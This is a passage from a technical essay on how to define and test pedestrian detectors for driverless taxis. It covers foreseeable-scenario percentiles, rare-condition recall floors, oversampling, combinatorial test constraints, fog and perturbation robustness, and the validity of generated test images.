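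The company can reduce this conflict by making the assumption depend on what the detector identifies. It might assume 1.4 m/s for an adult looking at a phone and 4 m/s for a child with a ball. But then a wrong label produces a wrong assumption about movement, as happened in Tempe, where Uber's software predicted that a woman it had classified as a vehicle would follow a traffic lane. When it is unclear whether a pedestrian is a child, the detector should report that uncertainty so that the planning software can use the more cautious value.

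### Turning foreseeability into a number

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's safety evaluation framework turns both parts of the foreseeable-and-preventable test into calculations. To assess cases where one car cuts in front of another on a motorway, for example, engineers record real traffic, pick out the cut-ins and describe each by a few parameters, such as the gap, the difference in speed and the sideways speed. They fit a statistical distribution to the values and count everything up to a chosen percentile as reasonably foreseeable. They then simulate a careful driver in every combination within that range. The system has to avoid every collision that the simulated driver avoids. The model driver in Regulation 157 comes from Japanese work of this kind.

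Road engineers have used percentiles of pedestrian walking speed for decades, mainly to time traffic signals. Knoblauch, Pietrucha and Nitzburg (1996) timed thousands of people at crossings in American cities for *Field Studies of Pedestrian Walking Speed and Start-Up Time*. Pedestrians aged 14 to 64 walked at 1.51 m/s on average, and their 15th percentile was 1.25 m/s, so 15 per cent were slower than that. For people aged 65 and over, the figures were 1.25 and 0.97 m/s.

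If the speeds of the younger group follow a normal distribution, the two figures determine its width. The 15th percentile lies 1.04 standard deviations below the mean, so

σ = (1.51 − 1.25) / 1.04 = 0.25 m/s

The 1st and 99th percentiles lie 2.33 standard deviations either side of the mean, at 0.93 and 2.09 m/s. A company that set its limits there would test its taxis with pedestrians who cross at about 0.9 to 2.1 m/s. Regulation 157's specific pedestrian requirement is that a lane-keeping system must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s, which is slower than the average adult in the American study. The regulation's general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions still applies to faster pedestrians.

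One objection to using percentiles is that they necessarily leave out rare events, which the test is supposed to be about. If the taxis pass 50,000 pedestrians a day, a range that covers 98 per cent of them omits 1,000 a day. The omissions also add up across parameters. If five independent parameters are each cut to their central 98 per cent, almost 10 per cent of situations have at least one value outside its range.

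The fitted curve can be even more misleading beyond the line. Children run into roads at 4 m/s every day, but the distribution above puts the chance of a pedestrian moving at that speed at less than one in a billion trillion, which a designer could easily take for impossible. The calculation fails because it used a sample of people aged 14 to 64 and assumed that the curve has the same shape far from the average as it does near it.

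Defenders of the method reply that situations usually become unpreventable before they become rare enough for the percentile to exclude them. Closer and more abrupt cut-ins, for example, are both rarer and harder to avoid. If the model driver already fails at the 95th percentile, moving the cutoff from the 99th to the 99.9th adds only collisions that no careful driver could have prevented. The exact percentile then hardly matters, which engineers can check by moving the cutoff and counting the preventable collisions this adds.

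This reply works for gaps and braking, where the extreme values are also the dangerous ones, but not for appearance. A person in a carnival costume, or a wheelchair user with an umbrella, may be far outside the usual range of what the camera records, but a human driver would see them from 60 m away and stop without difficulty. These collisions are preventable however rare the person's appearance is, so whether the company tests for them depends only on the percentile cutoff. The Japanese framework treats disturbances of perception, such as glare or rain, separately from disturbances in traffic. A company that follows it would still have to decide which people its detector must recognise, and how often they appear is a poor basis for that decision. It would be better to ask whether a human driver could have recognised them in the same conditions, though answering that requires measurements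 of human vision.

### Who can challenge an exclusion

Under the UN rules, the authority that approves the vehicle is the first to examine the company's exclusions. The company submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, and the authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The British representative said that the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities applied only to the authority granting an approval, not to authorities in countries that receive it (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A city in one country may therefore depend on how thoroughly an authority in another country has questioned the exclusions.

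No. 185 does not yet provide a complete basis for answering such questions. At the end of September 2026, the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, these include requirements with no provision for assessing them and assessments with no matching requirement. The guidance document could help, but the UN will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

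American companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after deployment, through investigations and enforcement. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a self-attestation that nobody reviews, and wants the agency or independent experts to check the claims. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge a system across the full range of situations. That concern is reasonable for testing every situation, but checking an exclusion is a smaller task. For example, without testing a vehicle, an assessor can notice that a company multiplied the frequencies of rain and floods as if they were independent.

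If someone gets hurt, a court can reconsider what the system should have handled. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Judges will consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective, and they can find it defective even if an authority approved it. They can also order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The company can generally defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but not by showing that its own developers had never thought of it.

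An injured pedestrian's lawyer would ask for the company's list of exclusions among the first documents. If the entry for smoke contains an estimated rate, its source and a date, the company can argue that excluding smoke was reasonable at the time. The lawyer can use an entry containing only the word "unlikely" to show that the designers foresaw smoke but never estimated how often their cars would drive through it.

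## How does the sorting change training data and test suites?

Once developers have sorted the situations, they can leave the impossible ones out of the detector's training images and test scenes. Rare but required situations need more examples than ordinary driving provides. They also need their own pass mark, because they hardly affect an average score.

### A floor for each rare condition

Suppose one in every 10,000 images that contain a pedestrian shows a wheelchair user crossing at night in light rain. If a detector misses all of these wheelchair users but finds 99 per cent of other pedestrians, its overall recall (the share of people present that it finds) falls only from 99 to 98.99 per cent. The company therefore needs a performance floor for this condition, which is a minimum recall on these images alone.

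Suppose the minimum requirement is a miss rate below 1 per cent. By the rule of three, developers need about 300 independent cases without a miss to support this with 95 per cent confidence. At the natural frequency, they would have to go through about three million pedestrian images to find that many.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent meets the floor, but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. If developers test 628 cases and allow two misses, its chance of passing rises to 39 per cent and the confidence stays at 95 per cent. They have to fix the number of cases and allowed misses beforehand. If they keep adding cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable, they can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

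The more rare conditions the company tests, the more likely the detector is to pass at least one test by luck. If it missed exactly 1 per cent of people in each of 100 rare conditions, it would pass about five of the 100 tests. To be 95 per cent confident about all the conditions together, the company needs about 757 cases for each.

These cases have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second records 50 images of a five-second crossing, but they all show the same person in the same coat. A detector that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in most of the others, so the 50 images are worth little more than one case.

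### Deriving the floor from a safety target

The 1 per cent above was arbitrary, and engineers in the industry struggle to find a better figure. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies that work on driving automation. One interviewee asked whether recognising 99 per cent of objects would be good enough, and also asked about a detector with perfect recall but 50 per cent precision, where half of the detections are false.

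Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a figure for an aircraft on the ground. A camera looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if it finds one. The safety target allows the system to miss a sign on at most two in 10,000 journeys along the ground. The camera delivers 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in each image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

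P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within the target as long as p is at most 0.124, and Pai sets the limit at 0.1. At that value, the system fails about once in 20,000 journeys. A network that misses the sign in every tenth image can therefore meet a much stricter target for the whole system.

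Pai also calculates that estimating the miss rate to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, requires 26,393 independent samples, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a larger error. Pai calls the formula behind this figure pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data, and suggests that other methods could require fewer samples.

The images come from one video of one sign, so they are not really independent. Pai acknowledges this and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, as long as developers verify the system on real sequences. For rare kinds of pedestrian, the assumption could be badly wrong even for that purpose. Suppose the taxi's detector misses one wheelchair user in ten because it never learned to recognise a certain type of chair. It will miss each of those users in all 12 images, so the system will fail in one encounter out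 of ten, about 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts. The taxi company should therefore set its floor for whole encounters rather than single images.

### Finding and staging examples

Some of the engineers whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed look for more data wherever the model performs badly, such as at night or in snow. Data on things that seldom appear is difficult to find. One interviewee said that images with animals are hard to collect and that developers need a way to search their recordings for them. If developers search with the detector itself, they will mostly find the animals or wheelchair users it already recognises. A different sensor, notes from safety drivers or recordings from streets around a hospital would be better starting points.

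A dataset's coverage depends on the variety of its images as well as their number. Another interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset contained "not just enough children, but also enough variety of children". The same problem arises if the company stages its missing cases on a closed road. If three wheelchair users each cross 100 times, the 300 recordings show only three people and perhaps three chairs. The company would learn more from 100 wheelchair users who each cross three times.

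The labels can also be wrong. One interviewee suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on rainy nights. If an annotator and the detector both overlook a person in a dark coat, the test doesn't count a miss because the person isn't in the labels. A detector can therefore meet a floor because of bad labels, and this risk is greatest in the conditions where the company needs the floor. A second annotator or a lidar recording, which measures distances with laser light, can reveal some of the people missing from the labels.

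The interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022, and most of the contacts came from the Swedish car industry. The interviews show which problems engineers had faced, but not how common these problems are or whether newer tools have solved them.

Simulators can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, trained a pedestrian detector on simulated images for an emergency braking system that itself runs in a simulator. They found that simulated data particularly limits the value of negative examples, which are images without pedestrians that a network uses to learn what to ignore. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled. If it has no shop-window mannequins, a detector trained in it can't learn to tell them from people, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal the problem.

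### The Scenic experiments

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) made it easier to produce simulated examples of a chosen condition. It introduced a programming language in which developers describe a kind of scene, such as a badly parked car, and set limits within which the details vary at random. Software then generates as many examples as they want. The experiments rendered these scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and used a network that detected cars rather than pedestrians.

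Fremont and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 images of general road scenes and tested it on three sets of new images:

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights, the network found as large a share of the cars as in general scenes, but more than a quarter of its detections were wrong. A minimum for recall alone would not have revealed these errors. Such errors could make a driverless taxi brake for people who aren't there, so a condition may need a minimum for precision too.

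They also tested whether a few examples of a difficult case can improve training. They took 5,000 images from an existing set and replaced 5 per cent of them with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such scenes rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent, and results on the original kind of image stayed about the same. Before the replacement, precision varied between runs by 6.1 points either way, which is as large as the gain, so a single run could have shown a very different result.

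Another experiment began with an image in which the network mistook one car for three. Fremont and colleagues varied the scene and found that the car's closeness to the camera contributed to the error. Training on varied examples of this cause evidently worked better than training on near-copies of the failed image. When they replaced a tenth of the training images with scenes of close cars, precision on general scenes rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, though recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. When they instead added cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image, precision fell to 78.7 per cent.

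### Generated images since 2025

Newer systems generate driving scenes with models trained on real footage. *FrozenDrive* (2026) generates scenes of hard-to-record conditions from text descriptions. It reports that driving models trained with these extra images perceive and plan better at night and in rain on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Night and rain are far more common than a wheelchair user crossing the road on a rainy night, so the result provides little evidence about how well these models perceive rare kinds of people.

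*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) converts real clear-weather images into bad-weather ones. A network trained on both sets, but on no real bad-weather images, then labelled every pixel of real bad-weather scenes. Its average overlap with the correct areas was 78.57 per cent. Testing on real images gives better evidence than testing on generated ones, but a good overlap for roads, buildings and sky doesn't guarantee that the network finds every pedestrian.

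Some reported gains from generated images come from longer training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) notes that developers often train first on generated images and then on real ones, which takes twice as many passes through the data as training on real images alone. When the researchers doubled the passes for real-only training as well, the advantage of generated images became negligible. Their own method, Dream4Drive, improved detection and tracking when the amount of training was equal. Generated images made up less than 2 per cent of its data.

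Generators also inherit gaps from the footage they learn from. According to *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), they often have trouble producing rare events because real data contains few of them. Its developers tried to counter this by training on 20,000 hours of footage balanced to include more unusual conditions. A taxi company with hardly any recordings of wheelchair users at night can't assume that a generator will draw them correctly.

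The company can train the detector on generated images and then check on real ones whether that helped. Generated images are weaker evidence that the detector meets a floor. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein argue that real-world tests remain essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. The 299 cases should therefore be real encounters, staged if necessary.

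### What oversampling does

Developers oversample a condition when they give it a larger share of the training data than it has on the road. Training reduces the average error over all the images. If wheelchair users at night in the rain make up 0.01 per cent of the images, learning to detect them barely lowers that average. If developers raise the share to 5 per cent, each type of error in this condition counts about 500 times as much towards the average.

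The network also learns the new frequencies. Suppose it has a separate class for wheelchair users and gives an unclear shape a 50 per cent chance of belonging to it. If its scores are accurate for a training set with 5 per cent wheelchair users, the correct figure on a street where they make up 0.01 per cent is about 0.2 per cent. The shape is much more likely to be something else, such as a pushchair. The error matters if other software uses the score to predict how the person will move.

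Oversampling a test set gives developers enough rare cases to check a floor, but it makes the overall average misleading. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by adding up how often each input that it gets wrong occurs in operation. If developers group the inputs into conditions, this becomes

P(failure) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where w is the share of a condition on the road and m is the miss rate in it. The table applies this to an invented detector before and after retraining on oversampled data. The balanced test set consists half of wheelchair users at night in the rain and half of everyone else.

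| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users at night in the rain missed | 5% | 0.9% |
| Other pedestrians missed | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Average on the balanced test set | 2.75% | 0.85% |
| Average with real weights | 0.50% | 0.80% |

The new detector looks three times as good on the balanced set, but it would miss more people on the street. If the fleet passes 50,000 pedestrians a day, it would miss 400 of them, compared with 250 for the old one. Only five of the 50,000 are wheelchair users at night in the rain.

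If the company used only real weights, it would reject the new detector and keep one that misses one in twenty wheelchair users in these conditions. It needs both a minimum standard for each rare condition and a limit on the weighted total. If it requires a miss rate below 1 per cent for the rare condition and a weighted total of at most 0.5 per cent, neither version in the table is good enough.

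### Testing combinations

A test suite should also cover combinations of conditions, but there are usually too many to test them all. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test, though testers can also require every triple or larger group. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example about fonts in a word processor, covering all pairs with 9 tests instead of 72.

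ComOpT, the tool that Li and colleagues built for driving software, applies this method to traffic scenes. Their example has three categories:

- weather: sunny, rainy or cloudy
- road: straight or T-junction
- action: drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn

There are 21 pairs: 6 of weather and road, 9 of weather and action, and 6 of road and action. A car cannot turn left on a straight road, so this constraint removes one pair and leaves 20. The tool keeps a table of these pairs. A first test with a car driving straight along a straight road in sunshine fills three cells. The tool then selects the permitted test that fills the most empty cells, in this case a U-turn at a T-junction in rain, which fills another three. It repeats this step until the table is full.

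Nine tests are enough here. In the table below, each cell is one test and contains the type of road:

| | Drive straight | Turn left | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| Rainy | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| Cloudy | T-junction | T-junction | Straight road |

The suite covers all 20 pairs but only 9 of the 15 permitted combinations of three values. For example, it has no U-turn on a straight road in the rain. Similarly, a suite for the taxi's detector could include a wheelchair user at night, a wheelchair user in rain and an adult on foot on a rainy night, and still omit a wheelchair user on a rainy night. Developers have to add such required combinations by hand or cover all triples.

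Covering a combination once is also not enough to meet a floor. ComOpT turns each abstract test into concrete ones by choosing a matching piece of the map and values within set ranges. For example, "cloudy" can mean 30 to 100 per cent cloud, with a little rain or fog. A few draws from these ranges can reveal a failure, but they can't show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

Li and colleagues found many failures in the driving software Apollo 6 when they tested it on a simulated part of San Francisco. They ran 15 abstract scenarios three times each, and 39 of the 45 runs had problems, including five with a collision or near miss. When the tool varied the scenes, for instance by adding a vehicle that might get in the way, 130 of 273 runs had a collision or near miss. The simulator gave the software the position of every object, so these tests did not examine perception.

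### A wrong constraint leaves no trace

The tool never generates a test that violates a constraint, whether the constraint is true or false. Suppose the taxi company tests two kinds of road (city street and dual carriageway), two kinds of light (day and night) and three kinds of pedestrian (none, adult and wheelchair user). This gives 16 pairs. Someone then adds a constraint:

dual carriageway → no pedestrian

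This removes two pairs, and the tool fills the other 14 and reports 100 per cent coverage. The report does not show that the detector has never been tested with a person on a dual carriageway, because the constraint removed those cases from the list the tests had to cover. The Tempe crash happened on a road where people did cross between junctions.

Constraints can also combine to exclude something that nobody intended to exclude. Wu and colleagues call the result an implicit constraint. Suppose one engineer writes that wheelchair users cross only at marked crossings, and another writes that marked crossings always have street lighting. Together, the two rules exclude every case of a wheelchair user crossing without street lighting, although this can happen when a street lamp is broken.

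The road network in a simulator can have the same effect as a constraint. Li and colleagues found rear and side collisions between vehicles but no head-on ones. They explain that the simulated part of San Francisco had no roads that allowed overtaking in the opposite lane, so a head-on collision could happen only if they programmed another driver to break the law. Real drivers sometimes do this, so the lack of head-on collisions is not evidence that the software can avoid them.

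Researchers have paid much more attention to applying constraints than to checking them. Of the 129 papers in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 106 are about generating tests that satisfy the constraints, and only a few are about finding, validating or repairing constraints. The survey also distinguishes hard constraints, which rule out tests that cannot run, from soft ones, which rule out tests that experienced testers consider unnecessary. This differs from the distinction between impossible and improbable situations, because a simulator can run an impossible scene, such as one with the sun directly overhead in a city outside the tropics.

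A wrong constraint does more damage if developers also use it to select training data. In the 2026 doctoral proposal *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe plans to map every recorded example to a scenario in the operating domain and require a minimum number of examples for each scenario, which would reveal many gaps. But Rabe also proposes to remove data the specified domain does not need, and to use constraints that exclude "implausible or irrelevant" scenarios, such as a car crossing a two-lane highway. If the taxi company deleted every recording that violated its constraints, it would destroy the evidence that a constraint was wrong.

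The company should instead search its recordings for violations before it uses a constraint. One confirmed image of a pedestrian on a dual carriageway refutes the rule above. Finding no violations proves little, as with any missing observation. The tool should also list every combination that the constraints remove, including those removed implicitly, so that a person can review them.

### The cost of each mistake

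When developers sort situations for a test suite, they can mistakenly include one that cannot occur or leave out one that the detector must handle.

| | Testing an impossible situation | Leaving out a required one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before deployment | Wasted data, computing time and engineering work | None |
| Effect on the test score | Lowers it if the detector fails | None |
| How developers may notice | They investigate the failed test | They search the recordings, or someone gets hurt |
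| Correction | Remove the test | Collect data, retrain and test again |

Tests of impossible situations can still do harm. Suppose the detector fails 60 tests with the sun directly overhead and five with wheelchair users at night. A developer who starts with the largest group of failures will spend weeks on scenes that no taxi in this city can encounter. Retraining on those scenes might also make the detector worse at something else, as when training on Scenic's images of close cars reduced recall on general scenes.

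The omission is more dangerous because it doesn't show up in the test results. If the company can't show that a situation is impossible, it should keep the situation in the suite and report the results separately, so that they don't affect the main score. It can't afford hundreds of staged encounters for every doubtful case, but it can run a few simulated ones. The full minimum number of encounters is for situations that the company has decided the detector must handle. If the detector fails in a doubtful case, that is a reason to find out whether the case is one of those situations.

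## Which changes to an image must a detector withstand?

The taxi company describes its required situations in words, but its detector receives only pixel values. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of about 6.2 million numbers between 0 and 255. The number of different images in this format has about 15 million digits. Almost all of them look like static on an untuned television, and no camera on a road will ever record them. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the meaningful images for a given task as a tiny portion of this space.

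The company's limit of 2.5 mm of rain per hour doesn't determine which images its detector must get right. In rain of 1 mm per hour, the lens may be clear, or a drop may sit in front of a pedestrian and blur them into the background. The drop can have any size, shape and position, so the same pedestrian on the same street can appear in countless different images. Drops also stay on the lens after the rain stops, and a lorry can throw up spray from a puddle when the sky is clear. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of conditions in the world from the distribution of sensor data, and point out that an ageing sensor can change the data even if conditions stay the same.

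The company can add parameters for the state of the camera, such as the share of the lens covered by drops. But if a drop hides a person completely, no detector can find them in that image. The company therefore has to decide how much change its detector must withstand.

### A limit on each pixel

Researchers often limit the change to each pixel value by a small number ε. If f is the detector, x the original image and x′ the changed one, the requirement is

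f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i

With ε = 8, most of the permitted changes look like faint noise, but networks can still fail on some of them because small changes in carefully chosen directions add up. Noise from a real camera sensor moves each value up or down at random, so the chance that it moves all 6.2 million values in the chosen directions is 1 in 2^6,200,000. Patterns close to the chosen one may also make the network fail, but random noise practically never produces those either. Such an image is therefore possible, but about as improbable as anything a designer will exclude.

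The same limit leaves out large changes that occur naturally, such as fog. In uniform fog, the light from an object fades with distance and light scattered by the fog replaces it:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−3d/V)

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and V the visibility, which is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (pixel value 40) stands 30 m away, just in front of a lighter wall (120), and the fog has a value of 200. If pixel values are proportional to light, the formula gives:

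| Visibility | Value of the coat | Change from clear air | Difference between coat and wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,000 m | 54 | 14 | 73 |
| 200 m | 98 | 58 | 51 |
| 100 m | 135 | 95 | 33 |
| 50 m | 174 | 134 | 13 |

The coat changes by 8 when visibility falls to about 1,750 m. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, so the requirement does not cover any fog for this pedestrian.

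### A limit on visibility

The company can instead limit the physical cause of the change. If T(x, V) is the clear image x with fog of visibility V added, it might require that

f(T(x, V)) is correct for every V ≥ 100 m

The word "correct" matters because a detector that misses the pedestrian in both the clear and the changed image satisfies the pixel requirement. Instruments can also measure visibility on a street, so the operating domain specification can use the same 100 m.

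For each scene, the values of V trace a single line through the space of images, and developers can test along it in steps. The steps must be small because a detector that works at 200 m and at 100 m may still fail at 150 m. The pixel limit permits far too many images to test this way, so engineers must look for a mathematical proof or search for failures.

The result is only as reliable as the fog model. For example, the formula above leaves out the halos that fog creates around street lamps and headlights, so a detector that passes in computed fog may fail in real fog at night. Developers should compare some of the computed images with photographs taken in real fog.

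The formula also doesn't show why the limit should be 100 m rather than 50 m. One way to choose the limit is to find the point where people stop recognising what is in the picture.

### Measuring what people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect a network's either. To apply this, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed for a human viewer. The setting of a filter won't do, because brightening a dark image makes objects easier to see and brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. They used

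Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF, visual information fidelity, is an established estimate of image quality that equals 1 if the changed image is as good as the original. They set Δ to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image.

The experiment tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast, selected using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. About 2,000 people on a crowdsourcing platform looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

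Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy dropped at Δ = 0.84. People's answers began to differ from those for the originals at 0.91. These thresholds produce two requirements for a network:

- Its accuracy on images with frost up to Δ = 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals.
- With frost up to Δ = 0.91, it must give the same answer as for the original at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

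Because the requirement on consistency needs no correct labels, a company could check it on recordings that nobody has annotated.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. On ordinary photographs, the shortfalls in accuracy were small, between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. For one network under added noise, the estimated shortfall was 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so the test could not show whether the network fell short. The differences were larger on a dataset of very small, blurry images, where changes in contrast reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent.

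The thresholds also differed between the datasets. For frost, people tolerated a Δ of only 0.61 on the small images. The taxi company therefore can't copy a published threshold. It would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians instead of cars, using images from its own cameras and streets.

Both requirements are relative, so a bad detector can meet them. In one of the paper's examples, a network that recognises a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones satisfies the accuracy requirement. The requirements also compare averages, so the company would still need its minimum recall for each rare condition.

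### Problems with the human yardstick

The participants judged photographs, not the street as a driver sees it. If a low sun overwhelms the camera and a pedestrian disappears from the picture, no participant can see the pedestrian, so the detector is not required to find them, even though a driver on the spot might have seen them. The UN rules compare a driving system with a careful driver, so the company should also compare what its cameras record with what people can see from the driver's seat.

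Hu and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver approaching a crossing has several seconds. People would probably recognise more with a longer look, so the thresholds are probably less strict than ones based on what a driver can recognise.

In other conditions, software can do better than people. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, the coat in the table differs from the wall by only 13 of 255 levels, which a person may overlook but a computer can measure. If the company stops improving its detector once it matches human performance, avoidable collisions may still happen.

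Human performance can't set the standard for lidar and radar data, because people don't drive by looking at it. An experiment on how many missing points people tolerate would have little relevance to driving. The company could instead use physical limits for these sensors, such as requiring the lidar to detect a person at 40 m in rain of up to 2.5 mm per hour. It could also apply the human standard to the whole perception system, which would then have to detect everyone a careful driver could see, using any of its sensors.

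### Invalid images from test generators

Developers also use programs that search for images a network gets wrong. Many start from a real image and change its pixels, and the result may no longer resemble a real input.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three such generators on eight networks that classify handwritten digits or house numbers. They trained another model on the same digits to estimate how well each generated image fits the training data. By this measure, 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid on average, and one generator produced only invalid tests.

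Invalid tests can make a test suite look more thorough. A common measure of thoroughness is the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. In one case, the valid images activated 69 per cent, and adding the invalid ones raised this to 81 per cent. A developer aiming for a high score would therefore have a reason to keep the invalid images.

The number of tests counted as invalid depends on the model used to check them. The original model rejected at most 46 per cent of one generator's handwritten digits for any network, while a different kind of model rejected all of them.

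Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if a person can confidently assign it one of the task's labels, whether or not it resembles the training data. They had 220 people assess images from five generators, covering handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. Automatic checks accepted 84 per cent of the images and agreed with people in 78 per cent of cases.

The automatic checks were stricter than people on some images and more lenient on others. One generator redrew house numbers in black and white. The checks accepted at most 1 per cent of these, although people recognised 61 per cent as house numbers. With photographs, the checks accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks that people did not recognise as anything.

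A valid image can also have the wrong label. The generators altered pictures of the digit 5, and the results were still labelled 5. Among the valid house numbers, that label was correct for only 38 per cent on average. One picture had turned into a 1, so the test would count an error if a network correctly read it as a 1. Similarly, if a generator painted a lamp post over a pedestrian, the taxi company's test would count an error when the detector found no one.

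*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that several studies define an invalid input as one under-represented in the training data. This definition is dangerous for the taxi company because images of a wheelchair user on a rainy night may be under-represented. An automatic check could then remove a test with such an image for the same reason that the detector is likely to fail it. Under Riccio and Tonella's definition, the test would stay in the suite, since anyone can see what the image shows.

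### Generated driving images

Newer generators produce much more realistic images. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used them to change the weather and surroundings in a driving simulator's scenes. Between 52 and 99 per cent of the resulting images were valid, depending on the method. The best method repainted everything except the road. In 108 simulated drives, the new scenes exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions.

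An automatic check discarded images in which the road had changed shape, with false positives as low as 3 per cent. This check is sensible for lane-keeping, but for a pedestrian detector it would also have to confirm that every person is still there and in the same place. The method also changes only the camera image. A road covered in generated snow has the same grip as before, so the tests can't show whether a car would stop in time.

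The company also has to be careful about which scenes a generator treats as implausible. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the description of an image and an image generator to draw the new version. The language model is supposed to avoid contradictions, such as a desert road covered in snow, which the paper calls "contextually unlikely". But snow does occasionally fall in the Sahara, so a plausibility filter, like a wrong constraint, can remove rare scenes along with impossible ones.

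Realistic generators still make mistakes. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), some of the generated driving images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects, and 6.58 per cent of all the generated images caused a detector to fail. The images that caused failures were no further from the original photograph than the others by several measures of similarity, but an image can be close to a photograph and still show an impossible scene.

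Pedestrians have received less attention than vehicles in this research. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 50 studies on the realism of simulated traffic and 12 on the realism of simulated pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

### Does a failure on an impossible image matter?

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in a simulated scene with the sun directly overhead, which can't occur in the taxi company's city. One view is that this failure is irrelevant to how the detector performs on the road, because no camera in the city will record such an image and correcting the error would prevent no collisions. A network must produce an output for every array of numbers it receives, and many arrays have no correct output. Dola and colleagues add that developers who have to sort through many invalid tests may abandon the testing tools.

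The other view is that the image can reveal a weakness that also matters in real scenes. For instance, the detector may have learned to rely on long shadows. It would then also perform poorly when a leaning glass facade reflects steep sunlight onto the street, which can happen in this city.

There is some evidence that failures on artificial images carry over to reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 computer-generated scenes in a real car, with real objects and a doll in place of a baby. The tested system performed the same on both versions in 89 per cent of cases. Ul Haq and colleagues found that large steering errors on simulated images always led to severe safety violations when the same network steered a simulated car. Many other violations came from small errors that built up over time, rather than from large errors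 on single images.

But both studies used scenes that could exist, so they don't settle the argument about impossible ones. The developers can settle it case by case by looking for a possible scene where the detector might fail for the same reason. If they suspect that the detector relies on shadows, they can photograph people beside reflecting glass or in diffuse light under a cloudy sky. If the detector fails there too, the problem is real, and they can use the photographs to correct it. If it works in every real scene they can think of, the failure under the overhead sun is a poor reason to retrain the detector or delay its release.

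### Patterns that someone puts there on purpose

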